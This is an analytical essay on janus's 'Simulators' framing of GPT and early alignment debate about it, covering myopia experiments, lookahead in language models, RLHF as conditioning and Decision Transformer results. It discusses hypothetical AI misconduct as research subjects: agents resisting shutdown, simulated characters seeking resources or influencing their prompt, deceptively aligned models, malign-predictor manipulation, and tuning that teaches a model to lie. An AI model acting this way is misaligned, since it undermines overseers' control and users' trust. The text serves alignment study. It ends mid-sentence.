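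Janus found it unnatural to describe GPT as an agent that valued accurate prediction. Such an agent should want easier text, try to get better at predicting, and resist being shut down. GPT's training rewards none of this, and janus would have been very surprised to see it. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence, which doesn't show that it preferred text that was easy to predict. A real document that has repeated a line four times will often repeat it a fifth time, so an accurate predictor would continue the loop with or without that preference.

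Gwern's description can still be right despite this objection if the role-player cares only about the line it is writing now. An actor who wanted only to deliver the current line well would have no reason to prolong the play or ask for an easier part. It is hard to think of a test of GPT's output that would distinguish such an actor from a simulator with no goal.

Janus's other reply was that the role-player is an extra hypothesis. The laws of physics are enough to explain the motion of the planets, without supposing that physics is an agent that cares about obeying them. Janus had also seen no evidence of a role-player behind GPT's roles. This is a good reason not to assume one, but it would no longer be if somebody found the same preference across many unrelated prompts.

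After speaking to Gwern, janus reported that Gwern's view was closer to seeing physics as an agent that minimizes free energy. In the theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, free energy is never less than the surprise, −ln p(x), of what a system observes. A system can reduce it by improving its model of the world or by acting to make the world less surprising. Someone who expects to be warm but is cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. GPT's log loss also measures surprise, but during training GPT can only revise its expectations, because the text is fixed.

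Janus called this reading "nuanced and valuable". It might imply that a world model like GPT has to learn the same kind of optimizing thought as an agent, which would make the line between simulators and agents less sharp than the rest of the essay suggests.

### Looking ahead through attention

Alignment researchers call a system myopic if it considers only its present output and disregards later effects. A footnote in "Simulators" concedes that GPT is not strictly myopic. At each position in a text, the network computes intermediate results as well as its probabilities for the next token, and later positions can look these results up through a mechanism called attention. Training therefore adjusts the calculation at each position partly for the benefit of later predictions. If θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the penalty at position j, the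 adjustment follows the sum

Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms in which j is greater than i reward early computation that helps with later predictions. In a detective story, for example, the network might start working out who the murderer is as soon as a muddy boot appears, because the name will come up in the last chapter. This does not reward the network for steering the story, because the author has already chosen the murderer and the network cannot switch to a culprit who would be easier to predict.

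Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this preparation matters. They trained one small GPT-2 network normally and a second, "myopic" one without the training terms that reward preparation. The normal network had an average loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27), and the myopic one had a loss of 3.40 (about 30). A network that could not look up earlier results at all had a loss of 5.33 (about 206). Most of the benefit of looking back therefore came from results that the network had already computed for its immediate next prediction, which they called "breadcrumbs".

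They also trained a network that received the ordinary network's results for earlier tokens and was trained only to predict the next one. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary network's loss on its present predictions by only about 0.02. But on an artificial task that was almost impossible without preparation, ordinary training did teach a network to prepare. Preparation also mattered more in larger language models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3 is more than 60 times that size, so the small effect in GPT-2 is a poor guide to GPT-3.

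### The steering experiment

In December 2022, Murphy and Megan published *Steering Behaviour*, which they believed to be the first public experiment designed to test language models for myopia. They asked each model to choose at random between two options. In a typical prompt, option A was an insult followed by conspiracy theories, and option B was "Hi, I am here to help". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. The letters themselves are harmless, so Murphy and Megan reasoned that a model that avoided "A" must be anticipating the words that would follow.

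The measure of preference was a difference in log-odds, which is zero if the model treats the two letters alike. Across 1,088 prompts, the four base GPT-3 models averaged close to zero. Of the four InstructGPT models, all but Curie, the second largest, clearly preferred the letter of the helpful option. The InstructGPT models showed almost no preference on another 1,122 prompts, where the options were both toxic or both helpful.

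Murphy and Megan later realised that a myopic model could produce the same result if it had learned to avoid any token close to toxic text in the prompt, including the letter "A". The prompts also came from about 25 templates and 32 sets of options, so they were not fully independent. OpenAI had trained most of the InstructGPT models in the test to imitate example answers and the model outputs that raters scored highest, without using reinforcement learning.

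Murphy and Megan planned a follow-up that would compare prompts where the letter alone was a complete answer with prompts where the model would probably have to repeat the whole option. If a model avoided "A" more strongly in the second case, they would count this as evidence that it was looking ahead. A commenter objected that an accurate predictor might also avoid "A". For example, if a prompt introduces a dialogue in which the AI never says anything offensive, "A" is unlikely because it would contradict the introduction. Murphy and Megan agreed that avoiding "A" in such a case would not be evidence against myopia, and said that their own prompts would not contain such an instruction.

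The result for the base models agrees with janus's argument but supports it only weakly, since nobody had claimed that a base model would avoid insults. A better test would give a base model a chance to make its own text easier to predict. Murphy and Megan imagined training data in which the word "this" is followed 9,999 times by an ordinary English word and once by a strange symbol and a long row of a's. A myopic model would almost never write the symbol, but a model that accepted a large penalty now for a long run of easy predictions might write it often.

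Behaviour that seems goal-directed might still belong to a character the model is simulating. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* proposed adapting existing tests of whether a system pursues instrumental incentives. In a discussion of the proposal, a commenter saw no way yet to distinguish the model's own behaviour from a simulation, except perhaps to look for behaviour that appears under a surprisingly wide range of prompts. Another suggestion was to run the tests in an invented language, so far from the training data that the model could not simply be imitating that data.

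### Choosing "a" or "an"

In a comment on the steering experiment, Gwern suggested an easier way to show that GPT-3 looked ahead. A writer has to know the next word to choose between "a" and "an". Gwern's prompt described a fierce orange predator from India in a zoo and ended just before the article. GPT-3 gave "a" a higher probability than "an", as in "a tiger". When Gwern forced it to write "an", it continued with "Indian tiger". For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, the probabilities were about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", but GPT-3 named an orangutan either way. Gwern found that many people, including some authorities, write "a orangutan".

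The reply was that this kind of foresight is harmless. GPT-3 anticipates the word "orangutan" in order to predict the "an" before it, and does not make its current prediction worse to improve a later one. A model that never makes that trade is myopic on this definition, however far ahead it looks.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for the same foresight inside networks. It gave five Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Before choosing the article, this model already had internal activity representing "accountant". Switching such activity off made the models worse at choosing "an", and increasing it fivefold corrected many of their mistakes.

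Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", selected "rabbit" in advance and built the second line to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this planning in Qwen-3. When they changed the activity that represented the rhyme, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not fit it any better. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result for other open models. Information about a coming word was present at the line break, but most of the models did not use it there and kept relying on the last word of the previous line.

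This evidence shows that language models look more than one token ahead, but looking ahead is far from having a goal. The network chooses "an" because it predicts that "accountant" will follow, not because it wants there to be an accountant. Most of the evidence also comes from tuned models, so it is a better guide to what such networks can do than to what they learned from next-token prediction alone.

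### Danger without a goal in the simulator

Janus accepted that the conclusion that GPT has no goals would be less reassuring if its output could still be dangerous, and cited *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story and commentary that the LessWrong user Veedrac published in early 2022. In the story, a researcher has built a very capable GPT with no wants, no memory between runs, and only about ten seconds' worth of human thought in each pass through the network. The researcher asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's output is a suggestion to buy them online.

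When the researcher asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The program and the model together make up an agent. The model produced the program because it was a good answer, without having the goal of creating an agent. In Veedrac's telling, a researcher who ran the program might start a growing number of programs that improved one another, all aimed at making paperclips.

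A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complained that it presented an intuition as an argument. The story seemed to imply that agency and optimization power are independent, which the commenter thought was plainly false. The model in the story is also not a pure simulator. Its developers have tuned it to give good answers, and the prompt describes it as smart and helpful, whereas a base model would give likely answers, which are often mediocre. If GPT-3 had written the program, it would probably have crashed. But Veedrac was right that turning a language model into an agent takes very little code. By April 2023, people on LessWrong were discussing how to align AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model in a loop to pursue a goal set by the user.

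The characters GPT simulates can themselves be dangerous. *Agentic GPT simulations* argues that GPT may not be subject to instrumental convergence even though the agents it simulates are. A character with a goal has reason to seek resources or avoid the end of the scene. Janus noted that a character who knew what was happening might also try to influence the prompt, since the character's words become part of it.

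Gwern doubted that a model playing a different character in every session would be too incoherent to carry out a plan, because circumstances often dictate what people do. Almost anyone who woke up in a chief executive's chair would deal with the problem a subordinate had just brought in. If the prompt records what "the executive" has decided so far, a series of slightly different characters could continue the same project without the network having any lasting goal.

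In a LessWrong post on 9 December 2022, Cleo Nardo described how agents inside a simulation might influence the predictor running it. The post starts from the Solomonoff predictor, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the facts so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had worried that some of these programs would simulate worlds containing agents who wanted to influence the predictor. In Nardo's example, Alice asks the predictor whether a box makes ice cream, when opening it would actually release gremlins. In one of the simulated worlds, gremlins who know about Alice's question send their own version of Alice a real ice-cream maker. This slightly raises the probability the predictor gives to the box being safe, so Alice is more likely to open it.

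Nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor, because it would need infinite computing power, and Nardo admitted that the gremlins' effect on it would be tiny. The worry was that a future GPT might answer Alice by estimating what such a predictor would say. It could reason about the gremlins as Nardo had, without simulating them. If GPT concluded that the gremlins would corrupt the predictor's answer, it would give the corrupted answer itself.

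This danger is remote, since a network trained on human text has no obvious reason to predict an imaginary machine's answers about ice cream. Nardo makes a better, more general point that "predict the text" and "predict what another predictor would say" could agree on all the training data and differ on a new question, and the loss alone would not show which rule the network had learned. The argument about the ideal predictor is still unsettled. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth described once thinking that this was not really an attack, because if an ideal reasoner took the gremlins seriously, people should too. Wyeth partly gave up this view after other researchers pointed out that the Solomonoff predictor has no built-in tendency to suppose that a predictor is computing it.

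### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning scores whole answers that the model has written and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If R(x) is the score of a text x, the quantity to increase is

J(θ) = E[R(x)], where x ~ p_θ

In reinforcement learning, the network's parameters determine which texts get scored, so training can reward an early token for what it leads to. Suppose that people begin an answer by writing out a calculation 20% of the time, and that the model is right 90% of the time when it does this and 50% when it guesses. Next-token training keeps the calculation at 20% to match the data, while reinforcement learning for correct answers pushes it towards 100% because calculating makes a correct answer more likely.

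The same pressure can also produce bad habits. Murphy and Megan gave the example of raters who punish false statements more than evasive ones, which might lead a model to be vague or avoid hard technical questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggested a related reason why base models plan so little. In ordinary training, a network that fails to plan for "an" still sees the right article when it predicts the next token. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake, so planning helps it more.

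None of this automatically gives a model lasting goals, because the score covers only one answer or one task. But the longer the task, the more often it helps to secure resources, such as access to a file or more time to work. These are small versions of the instrumental aims that janus argued GPT had no reason to acquire.

One commenter on the steering experiment thought the change was smaller than it looked. In the commenter's view, a base model already makes many implicit predictions about where a text is going, and tuning mostly finds the ones that help it get a high score. That is plausible for InstructGPT, whose tuning was very light compared with its original training, but much less so for models that did a large part of their training on long tasks, where the score depends on what they do.

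## Why GPT was said not to be a tool, an oracle, a genie or a mimic

In "Simulators", janus considered whether GPT, if not an agent, might be a tool, an oracle, a genie or a mimic, and rejected all four labels for much the same reason, that each describes only part of what GPT can do. GPT-3 responds to prompts like a tool and answers questions like an oracle, and OpenAI had tuned versions of it to follow commands like a genie. It is like a mimic in that its training closely resembles behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to copy recorded actions. Janus's argument works better against some of the labels than others.

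### A tool for no particular task

In 2022 GPT-3 looked a lot like Karnofsky's idea of a tool. People used it through an API, and it did nothing until somebody sent it a prompt and kept no memory from one call to the next. It produced only text, which a person could use or ignore. Janus accepted all this but thought it was partly a result of how people had chosen to run the model. GPT-3 tended to lose track of long tasks and make things up, which discouraged people from letting it work unsupervised.

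Janus objected to calling GPT-3 a tool because a tool is built for a specific task, as Google Maps is built for finding routes, and OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 for any of the tasks people used it for. GPT-3 could write code and suggest ideas, but it was not optimized to do either as well as possible.

A defender of Karnofsky could reply that this is the wrong test. Karnofsky counted a program as a tool if it left the decision to a person, and that definition doesn't limit a tool to one task. A spreadsheet is a tool whether someone uses it to plan a wedding or run a bank.

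GPT-3 is a tool in the everyday sense because it is useful on request, but that isn't a reason to trust its output. It lacks the feature that made Karnofsky's tools seem trustworthy. Google Maps shows the route that scores best on measures the driver understands, while GPT-3 shows a likely continuation of its prompt. If an engineer asks whether a beam will hold, and the prompt happens to read like a sales brochure, the likely continuation is that it will.

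The "tool" label is still popular. According to WillPetillo (2025), in *Simulators vs Agents*, much of the tech industry sees AI as a tool that is safe by default and dangerous only through misuse. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a post in the same series, finds this view implicit in ChatGPT's design and explicit in much of the industry's case for continued development. The example of the engineer with the beam is a small counterexample to this view because it involves no misuse.

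Alexander was not sure that dropping the label changed much for safety. Perhaps people could use GPT, as an unusually non-agentic AI, to detect or guard against agents, but Alexander remarked that this just repeated Drexler's argument for tool AI. The strategy is much the same, but Drexler's services were narrow, and an odd prompt can't make a translation service act like a villain.

### An oracle that aims at realism

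Janus argued that GPT was not an oracle, though the term seems a better fit because GPT's training rewards accurate predictions. Researchers tested GPT-3 as if it were an oracle, mostly with questions that had known answers. Janus traced this habit to supervised learning, in which people train a model on pairs of questions and correct answers. Researchers who test GPT this way assume that it is trying to answer correctly and that each question is a complete task, and Janus thought both assumptions were wrong.

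GPT predicts text, and an accurate prediction of text is often a false statement about the world. Suppose 60% of the pages that answer a question repeat a misconception, 40% give the truth, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of page this is. Log loss rewards matching these proportions, so training would push a network that nearly always gave the true answer to give the misconception more often. Janus pointed out that a model that always told the truth would also be bad at writing fiction or imitating celebrities on Twitter.

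GPT may also continue a question without answering it, so anyone who wants to use it as an oracle has to find a prompt whose most likely continuation is what an oracle would say.

Rejecting the oracle label also removes some old worries. Alexander recalled scenarios in which an oracle takes over the world to get more computing power for its answers, or reduces the universe to a uniform goo so that "a uniform goo" is always the right answer. These scenarios require an oracle whose goal is to be right, and next-token training doesn't push GPT toward that goal. But this also means users can't count on GPT to sincerely try to answer their questions, as an oracle would.

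### Answers that become questions

Janus's other objection was that GPT's tasks have no fixed beginning or end. The sentence "The answer is a question" gives four training examples. GPT is trained to predict "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on. The word "answer" is the correct output in one example and part of the input in the other three. When GPT generates text, each word it produces likewise becomes part of the next input, so the process has no natural end.

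Janus mostly used GPT-3 in this way, running some simulations for hundreds of pages. Janus explained that GPT-3 kept generating further questions in response to its own, and that these were more interesting than anything janus had planned to ask.

Someone who thinks of GPT as an oracle will look for a better question and then judge the immediate answer. Janus thought this was why researchers had overlooked multi-step reasoning. The alternative is to ask what the model should write first to make a correct answer likely.

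For example, suppose a user asks GPT-3 for 37 × 48, followed by an explanation. If GPT-3 writes 1,756 instead of 1,776, the explanation will probably arrive at 1,756 too, because it comes after the wrong answer. Asking for the working first avoids this.

Janus saw the same mistake in a more ambitious plan to have a future GPT predict an article, written 2,000 years from now, that solves the alignment problem. Even if a perfect predictor would produce a useful article, a limited one would have to state the result in the abstract before working anything out, and the rest of the text might only rationalise a bad guess. Published articles also leave out most of the false starts that led to the result. Janus therefore wanted prompts that started a search for the truth rather than asked for the finished report.

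This is good advice, but it is a little unfair to the idea of an oracle. Bostrom's definition lets an oracle think for any length of time before it replies. The AI Dungeon players who got characters to work through sums also wanted correct answers, as an oracle's user would. People missed multi-step reasoning because they were in the habit of treating the model's first output as its best attempt, and that habit came more from benchmarks than from Bostrom.

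### The genies OpenAI trained

The base GPT-3 model was a poor genie and bungled Alexander's direct command to "write a poem about trees". InstructGPT and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, followed commands much better. Janus agreed that these two models behaved like genies but replied that following instructions was only a small part of human writing, and so only a part of what GPT had learned to imitate.

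The argument that GPT is not a genie because it can do more than obey is fair for the base model, which can write an obedient assistant in one document and a rebellious one in the next. It is less convincing for InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions and so acts as a genie for its users, even if it could play other roles. If having a wider range of abilities ruled out being a genie, no general system could be one.

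It matters more how far tuning changes the model, which janus took up in the comments under the essay. In RLHF, developers can combine the raters' score for a text, R(x), with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, p₀(x). If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β)

If the base model gives two answers the same probability and one scores 0.01 higher, the tuned model with β = 1 is only 1.01 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring answer as the other. Tuning then works like evidence about which text to expect, much as a prompt does, and janus considered this compatible with calling the model a simulator.

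But janus added that the companies used far smaller penalties, and gave 0.001 as Anthropic's figure. With β = 0.001, the same small difference in score produces odds of about 22,000 to 1 (e¹⁰). A model trained to that point would write whatever scored highest and lose most of the variety in its training data. Developers stop training long before then, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

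### Whether ChatGPT brought the old categories back

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a commenter on LessWrong argued that the essay's case against the oracle label no longer applied. ChatGPT answered questions and had been trained to answer them well, so it seemed to be a prototypical oracle, though not a superintelligent one. The commenter also noted that, after tuning, the number the model gave each token no longer estimated how likely the token was to come next, but something closer to how good it would be.

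Alexander had held a similar view but gave it up in January 2023, after reading nostalgebraist's description of ChatGPT as GPT simulating a character. Alexander now thought that GPT could only simulate. If people punished it for simulating bad characters, it would simulate good ones, and ChatGPT had settled on a single character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If the raters had rewarded it for saying that it was Darth Vader, it would say that. ChatGPT is therefore correct when it calls itself a language model, but Alexander didn't think this showed that it knew what it was.

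The two views are compatible, because the commenter was classifying the assistant, while Alexander was classifying the network underneath it. The assistant answers questions and carries out commands, so "oracle" and "genie" describe it quite well. Alexander's claim is harder to test than it looks, because anything a model does consistently could count as simulating a character who behaves that way.

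Tuning also makes it less useful to distinguish the network from its character. A chatbot that nearly always writes as the same assistant is close to ordinary behaviour cloning, the one case in janus's table where the model is not distinct from what it simulates. The distinction still matters when a user gets the chatbot to write as someone else.

A tuned chatbot also differs from a true oracle because it is trained to get good ratings, and true answers don't always get them. The commenter who called ChatGPT an oracle thought this could be dangerous. Developers have much less data for tuning than for the original training, so a model might learn strange lessons from tuning, such as that using a racial slur is worse than cutting off someone's hand. If the raters had political biases, the model might learn to lie about its beliefs.

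WillPetillo wrote that real systems blend the properties of tools, agents and simulators, in a mixture that depends on how people train them. This is probably the most accurate description of chatbots, but it isn't enough to predict which of those properties will show up in a new situation.

### Cloning a universe

Behaviour cloning is the hardest of the four labels to reject. To clone a pilot's flying, researchers record the instrument readings and the pilot's control movements, then train a model to predict each movement from the readings before it. GPT is trained in almost the same way, to predict each token from the text before it. Janus conceded that "GPT is behavior cloning", but argued that it clones the behaviour of a universe rather than that of a single demonstrator.

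Part of the argument is that GPT can continue text unlike anything in its training data. Language is made of parts that people can recombine, so a model that learns how the parts fit together can handle far more combinations than its data contain. For example, 200 professions, 200 places and 200 problems make eight million possible scenes. Few of them can have appeared in GPT-3's training data, but it could still write about a lighthouse keeper in Peru with a tax problem.

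One reader of the essay gave GPT-3 each side's first two moves in a chess game, and GPT-3 continued the game to move 37. After a few moves, the reader could no longer find a matching game online, and judged that GPT-3 kept playing excellent moves for a while. GPT-3 was certainly not reciting an existing game. But Black's 13th move put the queen on a square that Black's own bishop still occupied, so only about the first third of the game was legal.

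A supporter of the label could say that GPT clones many people at once and that the prompt selects one of them. Janus found this awkward because the prompt changes with every token, so each "agent" chooses its own successor. This objection is more that the description is inconvenient than that it is wrong. Reynolds and McDonell's mixture of authors can account for the changing prompt by updating each author's probability as the text grows.

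The word "universe" is also too broad, because GPT-3 learned from what people had written down, and much of what happens is never written down. Still, janus was right that "cloning" suggests a limit on ability. A clone of one pilot should fly no better than that pilot, and people who called GPT a mimic often assumed that it could not surpass the people it imitated.

### The Decision Transformer

Janus cited the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learns from recordings of robots and games, as a "supreme counterexample" to this ceiling. Each step of a recording lists the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken, and the model learns to predict the action. When someone enters a high target for the reward, the model produces the actions that would usually go with such a result. The target does with a number what Sabeti did by calling a short story "award-winning".

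Janus wrote that the Decision Transformer had matched the best results in offline reinforcement learning (learning from fixed recordings, with no further practice) despite being trained on random behaviour. If that had been true, it would have been a striking case of a mimic outperforming the behaviour it copied.

A comment under the essay corrected this. The original Decision Transformer paper had used random data only for a toy problem, finding the shortest path through a small network of points. The commenter was on the team behind *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), which had run a harder test, training the Decision Transformer on recordings of simulated robots moving at random. The model averaged 3.9 points, compared with 100.8 when the recordings included expert movement.

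Their results for the same robots, in which 0 is the score of random movement and 100 that of an expert, make the comparison clearer:

| Recordings used for training | Plain cloning | Cloning only the best tenth | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Practice runs up to medium skill | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Medium skill | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
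| Medium and expert skill | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 99.1 |

CQL is a reinforcement learning method that estimates how valuable each action is. It did better than the Decision Transformer on random data but was still far from expert performance. Emmons and colleagues had used the Decision Transformer's default settings, which might have slightly lowered its score. However, their own simpler method, which they had tuned, scored only 3.8.

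The toy problem was much easier because random behaviour sometimes solves it. If the shortest path has five turnings with two choices at each, one random walk in 32 will follow it, and the model can learn from those walks. If a robot has to make 50 such choices correctly to walk well, only about one random recording in 10¹⁵ will show good walking. A model given a high target would then have to imitate behaviour that isn't in its training data.

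The commenter also objected to janus's claim that models like GPT had reached the best performance in games. Janus had cited *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, which reported a single model that played a set of Atari games at 126% of human level. But a reinforcement learning system trained on one game at a time did better, and the researchers had said they weren't aiming for mastery. The model's training data also included expert play, so beating humans did not mean beating the demonstrators. Janus thanked the commenter and promised to correct the essay, but the sentence about random data was still there more than a year later.

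### How a predictor can exceed its demonstrators

A weaker version of janus's claim holds up well. In the practice runs, the Decision Transformer scored 62.0 and plain cloning only 26.9, so asking for a good result made the model perform well above the average of the runs it had seen. But most of that gain came from imitating the better examples, since cloning only the best tenth of the runs scored 59.7. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the target for their own method on a walking robot. Their model could copy the medium walker or the expert in its data but nothing in between, so a target of 100 produced a score of 70 and a target of 110 produced 105.

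Better evidence comes from models that were given a goal instead of a reward target. In one set of tasks, the recordings again showed only random behaviour, but Emmons and colleagues treated whatever a robot happened to do as a demonstration of how to do it. If a random movement pushed a door to a certain position, the recording became an example of how to push it there. The trained model reached the requested goal in 96% of attempts with the door, but only 15% with a robotic claw. This is probably the closest match to janus's claim about a capable system that learned only from random behaviour.

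A predictor could also surpass its demonstrators by combining parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one traveller goes from the harbour to the market and then gets lost, while another starts at the station and passes through the market to the castle. Neither went from the harbour to the castle, but their recordings together contain a route. A method like CQL can find this route because it learns that the market is a good place to be. The Decision Transformer has trouble with stitching, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the model's central limitation.

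Giving the model a goal seems to help here too. In a medium-sized maze that required stitching, plain cloning scored 0 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.6. Cloning only the successful runs scored 37.2, and the model that received the goal's location scored 67.3. Emmons and colleagues speculated that receiving the location helped the model generalise, but they did not establish why it worked.

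Asking a model for an excellent result has another drawback, because some excellent results are luck. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, while another earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recording that ends with 10 points shows the gamble, so a model asked for 10 points will gamble and average 1 point. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) is about this kind of failure in Decision Transformers and similar methods, which researchers had not thoroughly tested in environments that involve chance. A language model might make the same mistake. If a user asked it for the diary of an investor who got rich in a year, the diary would probably describe a reckless bet.

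GPT-3 could surpass any single writer in some ways without solving these problems. Its training text covered more subjects than any person could read about, and at a low temperature it could leave out mistakes that the people who wrote that text made only occasionally. Combining what different people know is harder. A commenter who broadly agreed with the essay gave the example of a rap about the benefits of blood donation that also treats the evidence carefully. Few people would write one, so a base model is unlikely to do so either, unless the prompt suggests that one of those few is writing.

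## How alignment researchers first responded, September to December 2022

Apart from the correction about the Decision Transformer, most early comments on *Simulators* dealt with its central idea, and most were favourable. Charlie Steiner called the essay outstanding and praised it for bringing together many earlier ideas. The podcast episode *'Simulators' by Janus* (2022) was a reading of the essay lasting an hour and 48 minutes. It came out on 5 September 2022, three days after janus published the essay.

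LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, meaning they recommended it to the site's readers. The moderator who wrote the notice felt less confused about language models after reading the essay, and especially liked its account of how GPT can write several agents at once, or irrational ones, or things that are not agents. The moderator also praised the prediction orthogonality thesis and the argument that Bostrom's categories fit GPT poorly. The moderator liked that janus had argued from technical details, such as that GPT never continues its own output during training, and admired the boldness of looking for a general concept in "messy blobs of matrices". Janus had planned the essay as the first of a series without knowing whether the rest would appear, and replied that the reception had made the later parts a higher priority.

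Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, thought the prediction orthogonality thesis was central to why language models offered more hope than many other systems. Jermyn asked whether training might teach GPT to give up some accuracy on one token to make the next one easier to predict. Janus answered that in one sense it might, because training rewards early computation that helps with later tokens, and this could reduce accuracy on the present one. Janus had already acknowledged this in the essay's footnote on attention. But training never rewards GPT for choosing a prediction because of its effect on the text that follows, since that text is fixed. Janus added that incentives in training do not strictly limit what the finished network computes. Jermyn concluded that GPT might still make self-fulfilling predictions, though training did not specifically select for them.

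Other readers pointed out earlier work that janus had missed. One mentioned a neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had published around 2000, and another brought up I. J. Good's 1965 essay on the first ultraintelligent machine. Janus knew the essay only for its famous passage about an intelligence explosion, and had not realised how much Good had written about probabilistic models of language. Janus still thought this scattered work had done little to prepare people for GPT. Most of the alignment researchers janus had asked could not name any of it.

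### The "true name" objection

Janus had wanted to give GPT's kind of AI its "true name", one that would suggest its general properties as the word "agent" does. Joe Collman thought it was a mistake to assume such a name existed. If "GPT" means transformers trained on next-token prediction, Collman wrote, that is already its true name. He treated the kind of model this training produces as a separate question that only evidence could settle, and the answer might differ between models.

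Collman also worried that the label would lead to "motte-and-bailey" arguments, in which people make a bold claim, defend a more modest one when challenged, and then return to the bold one. The modest claim here is that it is usually helpful to think of GPT as a simulator. The bold argument would go like this:

1. GPT is a simulator.
2. Simulators have a certain property.
3. So GPT has that property.

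Collman thought the modest claim justified only a suspicion that a given GPT had the property, and that somebody would still have to check. For example, suppose the property is having no goals. A network that had acquired a goal in training might write almost the same text as one that hadn't, and people who had accepted the argument would have no reason to look for the difference.

Janus replied that a thing can have several true names, some more general than others. GPT-3 is a GPT, a GPT is a simulator, and a simulator is a machine learning model. A word for the wider class lets people make statements that apply equally to GPT, older neural networks, the image generator DALL-E, and n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. The word also covers designs that nobody has invented yet. Janus thought it was an advantage that it did not specify how a model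 works inside.

The reply answers the complaint about names better than the complaint about arguments. An n-gram model is also a simulator in this broad sense, but it can't write a smuggler with a workable plan. GPT-3 can because it predicts text much better, not because it is a simulator. The more interesting properties the essay describes therefore depend on the particular model, as Collman had said.

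Janus also said that a deceptively aligned model, which behaves as its developers want while pursuing another aim, would not be a simulator in an important sense, because its behaviour might change later. Janus admitted it was unclear how to tell a flawed simulator from a pretend one, and Collman doubted there was a clear line between them. This makes it hard to say what evidence would show that a particular GPT was not a simulator.

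### Speculators and speculations

The reader who had posted GPT-3's chess game, a user called metasemi, suggested the words "speculator" and "speculation" instead. In computing, a simulator usually reproduces some known system as faithfully as possible, whereas GPT mostly writes about things that never happened. Like speculations, its output can be fanciful, realistic or absurd.

Janus liked the suggestion but objected that a "speculator" sounds like someone with thoughts of their own, while "simulacra" suggests that any personality belongs to the characters. People already tended to treat GPT as a person. metasemi agreed. Janus conceded that "simulator" wrongly suggested perfect accuracy, and that "speculation" made it clearer that GPT was guessing from incomplete evidence. Janus proposed "speculative simulations" as a compromise, but the original terms stuck.

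### What human feedback does to a simulator

Alex Lawsen wanted janus to say more about RLHF, which the essay had barely discussed even though it was important to OpenAI's plans. One fairly harmless possibility raised in the thread was that tuning might make certain characters appear in response to more prompts without changing which characters the model could produce.

Janus said that the question was a very high priority and that Conjecture already had a project on it. In the meantime, janus pointed to a 2022 result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the technical name for the charge for moving away from the base model. With p₀, R and β as before, and p(x) for the tuned model's probability for a text x, training tries to maximise

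J(p) = Σ p(x) R(x) − β Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p₀(x)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. The best possible p is the one given earlier, proportional to p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β). Now suppose that the score is the logarithm of the probability that a text meets some standard E, and that β = 1. The formula becomes

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) P(E | x)

This is Bayes' rule for the probability of a text given that it meets the standard. Reinforcement learning would then have the same effect as conditioning the base model on the text meeting the standard.

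For example, say the base model gives two answers the same probability, and a rater would approve of the first 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Conditioning on one approval raises the first answer to 53%. Training with a β of 0.001 is like conditioning on 1,000 separate approvals, which would make the first answer about 10⁵¹ times as likely as the second. Real training stops far short of that, so janus thought the result probably depended a great deal on the course the training happened to take. The comparison with conditioning is therefore exact only for a kind of training the companies were not using.

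In September, Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* described the version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback as "efficient, to-the-point, and boring". In November, Janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described how tuned models lose the variety of a base model's answers.

The post at first blamed RLHF, but janus later added a correction, which appears in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*. OpenAI had probably trained text-davinci-002, the model the post discussed, by a slightly different method, in which the model imitated outputs that raters had scored highly. When janus asked which models had written those outputs, Jan Leike of OpenAI said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of the earlier models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have learned the habit from their outputs.

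The correction also affects whether text-davinci-002 counts as a simulator. Training a model to imitate selected outputs is still next-token prediction on a narrower set of texts, so by janus's definition the model was still a simulator, though the text it simulated was very dull. One commenter instead took it for an agent and compared it to a clerk who was "good at slavishly following instructions".

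### Asking for a paper from the future

Some researchers were already working with a similar idea before the essay came out. In June and July 2022, Jermyn and a researcher who writes as Jozdien published posts about "conditioning generative models". They asked what people could safely get from a predictor far more capable than GPT-3 by choosing the text it had to continue.

One use would be to get it to write alignment research:

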